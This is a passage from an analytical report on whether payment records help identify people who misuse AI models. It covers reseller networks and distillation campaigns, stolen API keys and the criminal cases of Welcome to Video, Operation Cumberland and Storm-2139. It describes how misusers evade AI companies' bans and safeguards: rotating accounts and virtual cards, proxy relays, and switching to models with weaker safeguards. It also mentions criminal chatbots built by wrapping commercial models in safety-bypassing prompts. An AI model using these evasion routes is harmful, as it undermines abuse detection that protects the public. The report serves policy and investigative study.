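Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, and its operators disguised them with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. A simple calculation shows what virtual cards do for an operation of this size. Suppose each card number pays for *m* accounts. When the AI company catches one account, a search for the same card finds *m* − 1 others. If 5,000 accounts shared 100 card numbers equally, one detection would expose another 49 accounts. If every account had its own number, it would expose none. (The number of cards here is invented,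 since Anthropic doesn't say how many Alibaba used.)

Anthropic banned the first pool despite its disguise, so something other than a shared card number must have connected many of those accounts. Anthropic says it generally looks for metadata and irregular activity typical of reseller networks, but doesn't explain how it recognised this pool or what identified Alibaba. The requests themselves may have helped, since Alibaba also used Claude to work on its internal systems for developing models.

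An issuer that supplied most of the virtual cards would have seen one customer use thousands of card numbers to pay the same AI company, which is far more conspicuous than a single $20 charge. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It didn't mention card issuers or payment processors, which seems like a gap. Even so, the cards could have come from several issuers, and the customer on file could have been a reseller or a shell company.

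Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic has published neither the billing records nor the metadata behind its accusations. Anthropic also has a stake in how people receive them. It competes with the companies it names, and it supports export controls on chips, arguing that distillation strengthens the case for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the September findings appeared alongside a US intelligence advisory naming six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

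### Why the payment can point to the wrong person

A misuser who goes through a reseller pays the reseller, which pays the AI company from its own accounts, so the AI company never deals with the misuser. Fraudulent resellers pay with stolen cards or use stolen API keys, so an investigator who follows the payment may reach a theft victim who knows neither the reseller nor the misuser.

| How the misuser reaches the model | Whose payment the AI company sees | Who may know more about the misuser |
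|---|---|---|
| Own account, virtual cards | The misuser's, under many card numbers | The card issuer |
| Own account, stolen card | The cardholder's | Possibly nobody in the payment chain |
| Reseller | The reseller's, or a theft victim's | The reseller and the firms that handle its customers' payments |
| Stolen API key | The key owner's | The key owner, if records of the break-in survive |
| Free account | Nobody's | Nobody in the payment chain |

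One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how hard a reseller can make it to trace misuse to a particular customer. Anthropic found an account that was registered with a randomly generated email address and run through anonymising infrastructure in the United States. The account had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

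The payment for that account could at best have led to the relay's operator. An investigator who assumed the payer was the user would have attributed a dozen people's work to one person. The operator used the same proxies (intermediary servers that hide where a connection comes from) as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned, which let Anthropic connect them. Its information about the customer came from the application, which described work at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory.

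This is better evidence of hidden access than of an attempt to cause harm. The proposed research aimed to weaken the virus, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases had bad intentions. But its investigators would have had the same difficulty identifying a customer with bad intentions.

Moonshot's customers were even further removed from the payment. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude, then displayed Claude's answers. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so individual accounts might have looked like ordinary light users. One user whose requests Moonshot forwarded was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. This user had no account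 with Anthropic and presumably didn't know that Claude was involved. Moonshot would have held any payment record with the user's name on it.

### Resellers with something to hide

A reseller's income may be easier to investigate than its spending. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that has no obvious connection to MiniMax and doesn't disclose one. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges with American models and train on them.

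Payments to Anthropic from this service would identify at most the shell company or the false identities on its accounts. But if the service takes cards, an acquiring bank or payment processor should have a file on it, possibly including the people who control it. In a case like this, a bank might be able to identify an organisation that the AI company can't identify from its own billing data, though the shell's paperwork might list only a hired director. Anthropic doesn't say how it connected the shell company to MiniMax, or whether any payment record helped.

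Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This route involves no suspicious payment to the AI company. The original users may have paid normally for access through an app or routing service that recorded their conversations and sold them. To find SenseTime through payments, an investigator would have to look at the vendors' sales.

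A network of fake dating apps involved both kinds of payment. The Chinese studio behind it got much of its access to Claude from resellers, and users in the United States bought in-app coins to keep chatting with what they thought were real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio could redirect users to outside payment processors and hide this from app-store reviewers. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities the studio used to publish its apps. Those companies and the processors were probably better placed than Anthropic to find out who received the money.

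Some resellers steal from their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer who paid for discounted access could therefore appear to be the source of a stranger's misuse.

### Stolen API keys

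Anthropic describes several groups that ran its models on stolen API keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The billing records tied these attacks to the company whose key had been stolen.

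An unexpectedly large bill can sometimes alert a key's owner to a theft. But a three-week attack can fall within a single monthly billing period, so a company that pays by invoice might not see the charge until the attackers have finished. Thieves can also keep the extra use on any one key small. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them.

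In the simple model of deterrence, a stolen key reduces the cost of access, *c*, to the cost of the theft, which may be almost nothing for someone who already breaks into companies. Checking the identity of new customers doesn't raise *c*, because the key belongs to a customer who would pass the check. More careful handling of keys would probably do more to raise it. Anthropic says that the most common source of stolen keys is legitimate customers who accidentally expose their keys in apps, websites or public code, which criminals search constantly.

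A payment record can still help after a key is stolen. The AI company can use it to contact the key's owner, who can cancel the key and look for evidence of the break-in. Investigators may then be able to trace the attackers through the victim's computer logs. Microsoft has also taken sellers of stolen AI access to court, where it could seek evidence from other companies.

A verified name, like a payment, can belong to a victim rather than the criminal using it. A Russian-speaking criminal group that stole keys from an AI vendor also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used those sessions to buy AI access.

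### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's threat reports often mention money, but usually the money that scammers take from victims. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains seven case studies. In one, a scam network probably based in Cambodia charged Indonesian men for a fake dating service through bank transfers and digital wallets. Another network posed as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams, and asked for fees in cryptocurrency.

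OpenAI doesn't say that subscription or API payments helped it identify anyone in these seven cases. It relied on prompts, language, location, public sources and, in one case, a lead from Meta. Some users made this easier, including one person in the dating scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The same operation included an API customer. OpenAI would normally have had some kind of payment record for that customer, but it doesn't say what the record contained.

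The conversations may have held better financial evidence than the billing records. The dating scammers asked ChatGPT to analyse their financial accounts and to write daily reports with an amount to extract from each victim. If such conversations included account numbers or wallet addresses, an AI company could help investigators find the bank accounts or wallets that received the money, without relying on who paid for the subscription.

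The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), has no payment evidence either. It covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI judged that one group was likely part of a private Chinese technology company's social media team, based on the group's language, its use of virtual private networks and the work reports it uploaded. OpenAI found signs that the other group was connected to China's public security system but couldn't establish which institution the operators belonged to. The name of a paying organisation would have been valuable in the second case, but there may have been no such name to find.

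Several of OpenAI's other cases also started from, or depended on, evidence unrelated to billing:

- In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an email address used to register a ChatGPT account matched one that had reportedly sent phishing messages.
- OpenAI (2025) connected a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those criminals.
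- A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which concerned another Cambodia-based network.

Payment records may still be useful to OpenAI despite this. Many ChatGPT accounts are free and have no payment to examine. Anthropic reports the same problem with an Iranian developer of malware, who used free Claude accounts across 16 separate organisations, each with a single user. OpenAI may also use payment matches internally without publishing them, since misusers who learn that a shared card exposed them can switch to different cards. The published cases don't show whether payment matching fails or whether it works and OpenAI wants to protect it.

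Google says more about how misusers avoid paying. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers late 2025, describes companies and researchers around the world trying to copy Google's Gemini models through legitimate API access. For one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, Google explains what the operators seemed to want and how it protected the model, but doesn't name them or say how they paid. The report also describes Xanthorox, a service for criminals whose seller claimed it had its own AI model, though it actually relied on commercial ones. A buyer of Xanthorox would leave a payment record with the seller, while the AI companies would see only the accounts or keys that the seller used.

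By May, the resale trade had become more professional. That month's edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes intermediaries that register accounts automatically and provide anonymous access to premium models. They subsidise their operations by abusing free trials and repeatedly replacing accounts. An account that lasts only as long as its free trial may never generate a payment, and any card on file might only unlock the trial. Anthropic described a similar weakness in February, saying that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for all three.

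### Where the traffic went after bans

In the best-documented cases, banned misusers moved elsewhere rather than giving up, which suggests that the bans didn't deter them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second. Anthropic also found that some accounts in the Alibaba campaign carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several developers could apparently use the same reseller networks.

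Replacing accounts is probably a minor expense for a campaign this large. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two pools together contained 10,000 accounts and each account cost $40 to set up. The total would be $400,000, or about a quarter of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges. Doubling the set-up cost would add another quarter of a cent per exchange, which a company trying to improve its leading models could easily accept.

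A smaller operator also returned quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. One of the scientists had asked for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, but Anthropic's safety system blocked the requests. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was continuing to develop the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic doesn't say how the operator paid for these subscriptions. If the operator had reused a card, the case would have been a direct test of payment matching.

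The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner companies that don't retain customers' data. The operator also began sending requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Some of the misuse therefore moved to new accounts and some to other AI companies. Anthropic's billing records could reveal only the move to new accounts.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, changed targets for a similar reason. It tried to collect answers about cyberattacks from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This is unusually clear evidence of displacement because Anthropic could see the reason for the move, but that reason had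 nothing to do with payment.

Public accusations don't seem to have deterred the companies that Anthropic named in February. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek then, but in July it counted more than 12.1 million in 14 days. Moonshot's total was 3.4 million in the February disclosure and over 23 million for May to July. Anthropic doesn't say how long the earlier campaigns lasted, and it has since improved its detection, so the figures don't give a reliable growth rate. But the activity continued despite the bans and the publicity.

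Individuals also come back after being banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. In 2026, OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Anthropic also banned a person in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to publish fake news, and said it expected further attempts. Some of these returns may become harder now that Anthropic can demand identity documents when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

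Nobody outside the companies can tell how typical these returns are, because neither Anthropic's two reports nor OpenAI's February and June reports give the total number of banned accounts, the share with a payment method, or the proportion of banned users who come back. Even an honest count of returns would be too low, because someone who comes back with a new card, email address and connection looks like a new customer. A company could still publish how often new accounts use a card it has already banned, and how long those accounts stay open. A high rate would show that payment matching catches some people, while a low rate could mean either that few try to return or that most change cards.

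## Criminal and civil cases in which misusers were identified

Police can demand records that AI companies never see, such as the customer file behind a bank card or a PayPal account, so if payments can lead to people who misuse AI, criminal cases should include some examples. Of four AI-related cases from 2025 and 2026, only one clearly involved a payment that helped investigators find someone. That payment went to a website selling AI-generated abuse material, and no AI company is known to have received it.

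Investigators vary in how much they reveal about how they identified someone. A payment trail counts as decisive if they credit it with finding the person, and as supporting if it added to other leads. It counts as absent if they describe a different lead and mention no payments, and as undisclosed if they don't explain whether or how payments helped.

### Welcome to Video

The clearest success is the case against Welcome to Video, which did not involve AI. Welcome to Video was a child sexual abuse site on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software that hides locations. It had more than 250,000 videos, and its users paid in bitcoin. SiliconANGLE reported that, according to the US Justice Department, tax investigators found the server and identified the administrator by tracing bitcoin transactions. They could trace the payments because bitcoin transactions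 are recorded on a public ledger.

South Korean authorities, working with US agencies, arrested the operator on March 5, 2018, according to Courthouse News. Investigators then pursued the site's users for about a year and a half, and in 2019 the Justice Department announced that 337 of them had been arrested. Washington Examiner's *DOJ arrests hundreds in global cryptocurrency child pornography website bust* reports that the seized server had more than a million bitcoin addresses. The number of addresses doesn't show how many people paid, because a site can generate addresses that nobody uses. The Justice Department said it could trace users through their transactions, so the payments exposed buyers as well as the operator.

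### Operation Cumberland

Operation Cumberland was a similar investigation into AI-generated child abuse material that a Danish man allegedly produced and distributed through his own website. According to BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*, users made a "symbolic online payment" to get a password. Police arrested the man in November 2024. By late February 2025, the operation, coordinated by the EU's police agency, Europol, had led to 25 arrests. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* reports 273 identified suspects.

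The best evidence about payments concerns one user in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Local police identified and arrested him after Europol sent them information. According to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*, he was identified because he had access to the website and had paid for a subscription through PayPal. The Council says police needed production orders, which make a company hand over data it holds, to obtain subscriber, account and transaction records.

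PayPal's records were at least supporting evidence and may have been decisive, but the Council doesn't say whether Europol's tip already included a name. The Council also seems to be partly inferring which legal powers the police used, since it wrote the summary to illustrate an international treaty on cybercrime.

The size of the payment probably mattered very little. PayPal has the same account details whether a customer pays $2 or $200. In that respect, a small payment for a password is much like a $20 purchase of API credit, except that the password purchase was itself suspicious.

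It is less clear how police first found the Danish operator. Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) says that investigators noticed him through the platform he used to distribute the material, but does not mention a payment lead. It is also unclear which AI model he used. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there was no AI purchase to trace.

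### Why one seller can expose hundreds of buyers

In both investigations, police arrested the operator first and most of the users later. This order can save a great deal of work. Suppose it takes *F* days to find a seller and obtain the customer records, and *v* days to follow up each buyer in them. Finding the same buyer without those records takes *u* days. For *n* buyers, the route through the seller takes *F* + *nv* days, while separate investigations take *nu* days. The route through the seller is faster when

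*n* > *F* / (*u* − *v*)

If *F* is 1,000 days, *v* is 3 days and *u* is 50 days (all invented figures), investigators save time when the seller has at least 22 buyers. With 273 buyers, they would need 1,819 days instead of 13,650.

A criminal seller's customer list is also good evidence by itself. Anyone who paid Welcome to Video is an obvious suspect, though somebody else may have used their account. An AI company's customer list is nearly useless as evidence because almost everybody on it is innocent. If one customer in 10,000 is a misuser (again, an invented figure), a list of a million customers contains only 100 misusers. A reseller's list could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how many of its customers only wanted cheaper access.

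A lone buyer is harder to find because the investigator usually has to start from the harm. A phishing email doesn't normally show which model wrote it, let alone which account was used. Even if the investigator guesses the right AI company, they still have to find one account among millions and then get the buyer's name from the card issuer. Very little of this work helps identify the next buyer.

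Going through the seller helps only if investigators can get the seller's records. If the seller deletes them or keeps them in a country that won't cooperate, the buyers may remain unidentified even after investigators learn the seller's name.

### Storm-2139

In its lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139, Microsoft identified several alleged suppliers but not their users. The group used API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to make sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited content. According to *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025), it offered this access through a fee-based platform.

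A user of the scheme typed a prompt into software called de3u, which sent it through a relay server to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with a stolen key. OpenAI's image model DALL·E created the picture there, and the relay saved a copy on an Amazon-hosted computer in Virginia. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024, but its billing records would have identified only the keys' owners, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

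CyberScoop reported that when Microsoft sued ten unknown people in December 2024, it could identify them only by their websites and tools. Two months later, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four people who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says it identified the suspect in Iran through "investigation and discovery". Discovery lets parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence, including from outside companies. Microsoft doesn't explain how it identified the other three.

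Microsoft connects the suspects to websites, code repositories and stolen keys. It could have used discovery to get payment records, but it doesn't say that it did. Two of the four suspects published code under account names that closely resembled their aliases, so their online names may have been a better lead than their payments.

Microsoft named four of the six people it accused of providing the infrastructure, but none of the seven users. It listed four users by alias and gave only an apparent country of residence for the other three, who didn't seem to have made prohibited content. A private company can't search suspects' homes or arrest them, so Microsoft may never have seen a list of who paid.

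Microsoft dropped its claims against an unnamed suspect in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* mentions a second American, in Florida, whose name Microsoft also withheld. If payment evidence helped to identify either of them, it might become public only in a prosecution.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

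Investigators may not need a payment trail to find a possible suspect if the attacker is careless. From late September to early October 2026, somebody attacked banks and other financial firms in South Korea. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool for testing network security, and several AI models.

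CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that the US security firm found servers connected to the campaign, on which the attacker had left chat logs in open folders. In one session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user asked for a CV that presented the hacking results as the work of a security researcher. According to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), the request included a Telegram account, an age, an education history and a location in the Chinese province of Guangdong.

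CrowdStrike found the same Telegram username in other activity, including a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. The match helps link operations to each other but is weaker evidence of who the attacker is. An earlier date of birth in the logs didn't match the age in the CV request, and a hacker could also invent a CV. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Reuters called a phone number listed in CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

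CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but says it can't definitively identify them. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that, as of October 8, South Korean police were still examining whether an individual or a group was responsible.

The public accounts of how CrowdStrike found this suspect include no payment evidence, so this report counts the payment trail as absent, though one may exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached a DeepSeek model through a reseller, which might know how its customer paid. Some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions also ran on models from Zhipu and xAI, so investigators may need to approach several companies to find every payment.

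In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) argues that an identity register for AI users would not have done any better, because the suspect had left their own files exposed. This seems too strong, since CrowdStrike has a possible suspect, and a verified customer record or a payment could help confirm or rule out the person described in the CV. But Avis is right that CrowdStrike got this far without an identity check.

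### Warrants to AI companies

US investigators have asked an AI company for payment data in at least one known case. In 2025, Homeland Security Investigations agents were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* attributes the government's request to this conversation, so the lead didn't come from a payment.

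Agents obtained a warrant for the OpenAI account behind a set of ChatGPT prompts. The prompts were apparently harmless but specific enough to support the warrant. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*, according to heise's *Precedent*. The warrant covered names, addresses, other conversations and payment data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). The government later arrested a suspect.

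Heise attributes the identification to ChatGPT data, but the payment trail is undisclosed, and without the spreadsheet nobody can tell whether payment data contributed. The case therefore does not prove that AI billing records can identify a criminal. The suspect also used ChatGPT, but the known prompts were not misuse of the model.

The case does suggest how payments could help identify a lone user. A long answer from a model is unlikely to appear in two accounts word for word, so Pfefferkorn thought the warrant was very unlikely to pick out the wrong user. Investigators can therefore use conversations to narrow millions of accounts down to one, and payment details might then provide a name. But they need some of the text first, which in this case the suspect gave them.

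Other warrants seek records about a suspect who has already been identified. The FBI already knew who the suspect was when it obtained their prompts to Grok from xAI, according to Stanford CIS (2026). The xAI warrant is sealed. No prosecution from 2026 is widely known to have cited an AI company's billing records, although one could be sealed or have received little attention.

### What identified each suspect

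| Case | Main lead | Payment trail | Furthest public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome to Video | Bitcoin tracing, then the seized server | Decisive | Operator convicted, 337 users arrested |
| Cumberland: website operator | His distribution platform | Undisclosed | Arrest |
| Cumberland: user in Banja Luka | Europol tip, website access and PayPal payments | Supporting | Arrest |
| Storm-2139: alleged suppliers | Unspecified "investigation and discovery" for at least one | Undisclosed | Four people named in a civil suit |
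| South Korean bank attacks | Personal details in exposed chat logs | Absent | Possible suspect, no public name or charge by October 8 |
| Warrant for a ChatGPT user | Prompts shared with an undercover agent | Undisclosed | Arrest |

In both cases where payments demonstrably helped, customers were paying an illegal website. These cases are good evidence that tracing the income of a nudify service or a criminal reseller helps, but much weaker evidence that tracing someone's ChatGPT subscription does.

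### From identification to conviction

Investigators can identify a suspect long before they can convict them. In Operation Cumberland, police had arrested 25 of the 273 identified suspects, about 9%, as of February 2025. Europol expected more arrests, so the share probably rose. Prosecutors also need evidence of who used a PayPal account, which could come from the 33 houses police had searched and the 173 devices they had seized.

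In the Welcome to Video case, Greenwich Free Press' *Hundreds Charged Worldwide in Darknet Child Porn Website Funded by Bitcoin* reports that the operator had been convicted in South Korea and was serving a sentence there. One user in Connecticut pleaded guilty and received 60 months in prison. The Justice Department announced the 337 arrests together with charges that courts still had to decide, so the number of arrests is not a count of convictions.

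Europol planned home visits, warning letters and social media messages for people whom police identify but don't arrest. With a customer list, police can contact buyers even when they lack the evidence or time to prosecute. A letter might frighten an occasional buyer who thought a small online payment was anonymous. Europol's plan doesn't show that these measures work, though, and a committed offender might switch to a less traceable payment method.

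An American court can rule against a Storm-2139 suspect in Iran, but it probably can't make them appear or pay damages. In the simple deterrence model, Microsoft raised *p*, the chance of identification, without necessarily raising *L*, the loss that follows. Schneier wasn't sure the lawsuit would matter in the end. According to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Continues Crackdown On Global GenAI Cybercrime Network*, Microsoft reported that the complaint had caused a stir among the group's members, though that doesn't show that anyone stopped.

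The South Korean case hasn't clearly reached even the first stage. If the attacker does live in China, South Korean police will probably need help from Chinese authorities to question them or obtain a reseller's records.

### Investigations that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often payment tracing works, because police rarely announce that a trail ended at an anonymous prepaid card. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators follow payments in 1,000 cases and find the right person in 50. If they publish 20 of the successes and one of the 950 failures, the success rate among published cases will be about 95%, while the true rate is 5%. Even a fairly mild reluctance to publish failures would make tracing look more successful than it is.

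Carelessness also played a large part in two of these cases. One suspect shared ChatGPT conversations with a stranger who turned out to be a federal agent, and another left chat logs where anyone could open them. Misusers who avoid such mistakes may also be better at hiding payments.

Secrecy can also bias the evidence in the other direction. Investigators, like AI companies, may keep quiet about a method that works, and prosecutors may not mention a payment trail if a seized laptop provides stronger evidence. OpenAI received 57 government requests for non-content data in the second half of 2024 and 620 in the first half of 2026. These totals exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI can report only in ranges, such as 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

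Anthropic receives far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 requests for non-content data, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in response to seven of the requests. Neither company reports how many of its responses included payment details or helped investigators identify someone. OpenAI's figures could include anywhere from almost no successful identifications to a few hundred.

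## Measuring the income of services that sell AI misuse

In the criminal cases where payments clearly helped, customers were paying an illegal website. Other sellers offer criminals chatbots without safety restrictions or make fake nude pictures to order. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out how much these businesses earn and which companies handle their money. Academics and journalists can't demand bank records, so they collect adverts, inspect payment pages, sometimes buy the product, and read public cryptocurrency ledgers. They have found many prices and payment companies but few reliable income figures.

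### Adverts and test purchases

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied criminal services built on language models. They searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Sorting the listings with GPT-4 and then checking them by hand left 25 adverts for 14 services from 11 sellers. One seller had posted 11 of the adverts.

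Eight of the 14 services charged a monthly subscription, from about $65 to $199. A conventional computer worm cost $399 on the same kind of market. The cheapest AI services mostly used an ordinary commercial model with a prompt designed to bypass its safety training, so they cost little to set up.

The researchers then tried to obtain the products. They always asked for a free copy first, and obtained two products for free and seven by paying. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their cryptocurrency and never gave them access, and other would-be customers of WormGPT complained of similar treatment. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to deal with them. Some of this market's income therefore probably comes from cheating would-be criminals, so even an exact income figure wouldn't measure how much misuse took place.

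The storefronts of WormGPT, FraudGPT and XXXGPT used cryptocurrency checkouts from Sellix.io or BTCPay Server. The difference matters to an investigator because Sellix is a company that can hold records on a seller or stop serving that seller, while BTCPay Server is free software that sellers can run themselves.

### Following a bitcoin payment

A test purchase can reveal the address where a seller receives cryptocurrency. Blockchain tracing starts from such an address and looks for others with the same owner. Here is a small example with invented addresses and amounts:

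1. A researcher buys a subscription. The checkout page shows address A, and the researcher sends it 0.003 bitcoin.
2. A week later, a new transaction appears on the ledger. It spends 0.003 bitcoin from A, 0.005 from B and 0.004 from C. It sends 0.010 to address D and 0.0019 to address E, and the remaining 0.0001 is a fee.
3. Nobody can spend from an address without its private key, a secret code. The researcher infers that one owner probably controls A, B and C, and adds up everything those addresses have received as a first estimate of the seller's income.
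4. Bitcoin software normally returns the unspent part of a payment to the payer as change, often at a new address. The round 0.010 looks like a deliberate payment and the 0.0019 looks like change, so the researcher adds E to the seller's group.
5. D turns out to belong to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Tracing companies keep lists of exchange addresses, which they can build partly by making small deposits themselves.

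The researcher has to stop there, because the ledger contains no names. The exchange knows which customer's account received the 0.010 bitcoin. If it checked that customer's identity, police can ask for the name, though the customer may be someone the seller hired to cash out. If the coins never reach a company that identifies its customers, investigators need a different lead, such as an email address or a seized computer.

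Meiklejohn and colleagues used the rule in step 3 in an influential 2013 study of bitcoin. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) describes it as the safest and most effective grouping rule in use. One test used 37,585 wallets that a researcher obtained through a flaw in a lightweight bitcoin program. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), the rule can identify more than 69% of the addresses in wallets of this kind. But these wallets belonged to ordinary users, and a careful seller could avoid spending from two addresses together.

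### Where tracing goes wrong

The rule in step 3 fails when unrelated people put their coins into one transaction, as in some kinds of mixing. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) explains that such a transaction also merges the groups of addresses the rule had already built around each person's address. If a seller who has earned $30,000 mixes coins once with a stranger whose addresses have received $2 million, the software may attribute all $2.03 million to a single owner. An analyst can try to exclude transactions that look like mixing, but some mixing transactions will look ordinary.

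The guess about change in step 4 is riskier. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many versions of it on transactions where the change was already known. One version, which looks for round amounts, had a true positive rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% sounds low, but tracing can involve a long series of guesses. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 transactions would be

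1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

and a single error can add a stranger's whole wallet to the group. Another version had a false positive rate of almost 13%.

When an investigator uses tracing to decide which exchange to approach, the exchange's records may expose these errors. Income estimates often have no such check, so the errors matter more there. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value* warns that a wrong grouping could contribute to a false conviction.

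### WormGPT's income

Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, one for bitcoin and one for ether. Between July 20 and September 12, 2023, the addresses received 84 payments, which the researchers valued at $28,325. They checked that the amounts fit the seller's prices.

The dollar conversion seems wrong, however. The researchers valued 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, while the market price in those weeks was roughly $25,000 to $30,000. They also valued 2.41 ether at $1,542, or about $640 each, when ether traded at roughly $1,500 to $1,900. At those market prices, the two addresses received only about $10,000 to $12,000 in total.

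This is a minimum for WormGPT's sales, because it may have had other addresses, and it doesn't account for costs. But it suggests that the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023 was a small business. Buyers also have alternatives that don't involve paying a seller. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings for uncensored models on three underground forums, along with instructions for building substitutes for WormGPT. It also reports that some apps based on uncensored models appear to earn significant revenue, so WormGPT may not be representative of the whole market.

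### Prices and donations on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which closed in 2025, was the largest open website for sexual deepfakes. Han, Li and colleagues collected its public pages in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). The site had about 43,000 videos and a forum where people could commission new ones. Buyers had posted 830 paid requests but mostly negotiated prices in private. The researchers found only 58 posts with usable prices, which ranged from $1 to $1,500. The average price sellers advertised was $87.50.

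Multiplying 830 by $87.50, which gives about $73,000, is a poor way to estimate the market's income because some buyers never received a video and others may have ordered several more in private. About 10 to 15 sellers wrote a disproportionate share of the forum's replies, and one answered 531 requests.

Han and colleagues also collected 292 Bitcoin addresses that video makers had posted for donations. About 20% of these had received at least $1,000 since their owners joined the site. The researchers did not call this deepfake income because they couldn't tell what the payments were for. A person can use one address to sell deepfakes, receive a salary and move savings, and these payments look much the same on the ledger. This caution seems right, and it applies to many larger estimates too.

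The site also sold its own tokens through a cryptocurrency payment processor. The researchers would have had to buy tokens repeatedly to find the receiving addresses, and they decided not to because the purchases would have funded the site. Lin and colleagues did pay for criminal chatbots, with approval from their university's ethics board. Such test purchases give researchers some of their best evidence.

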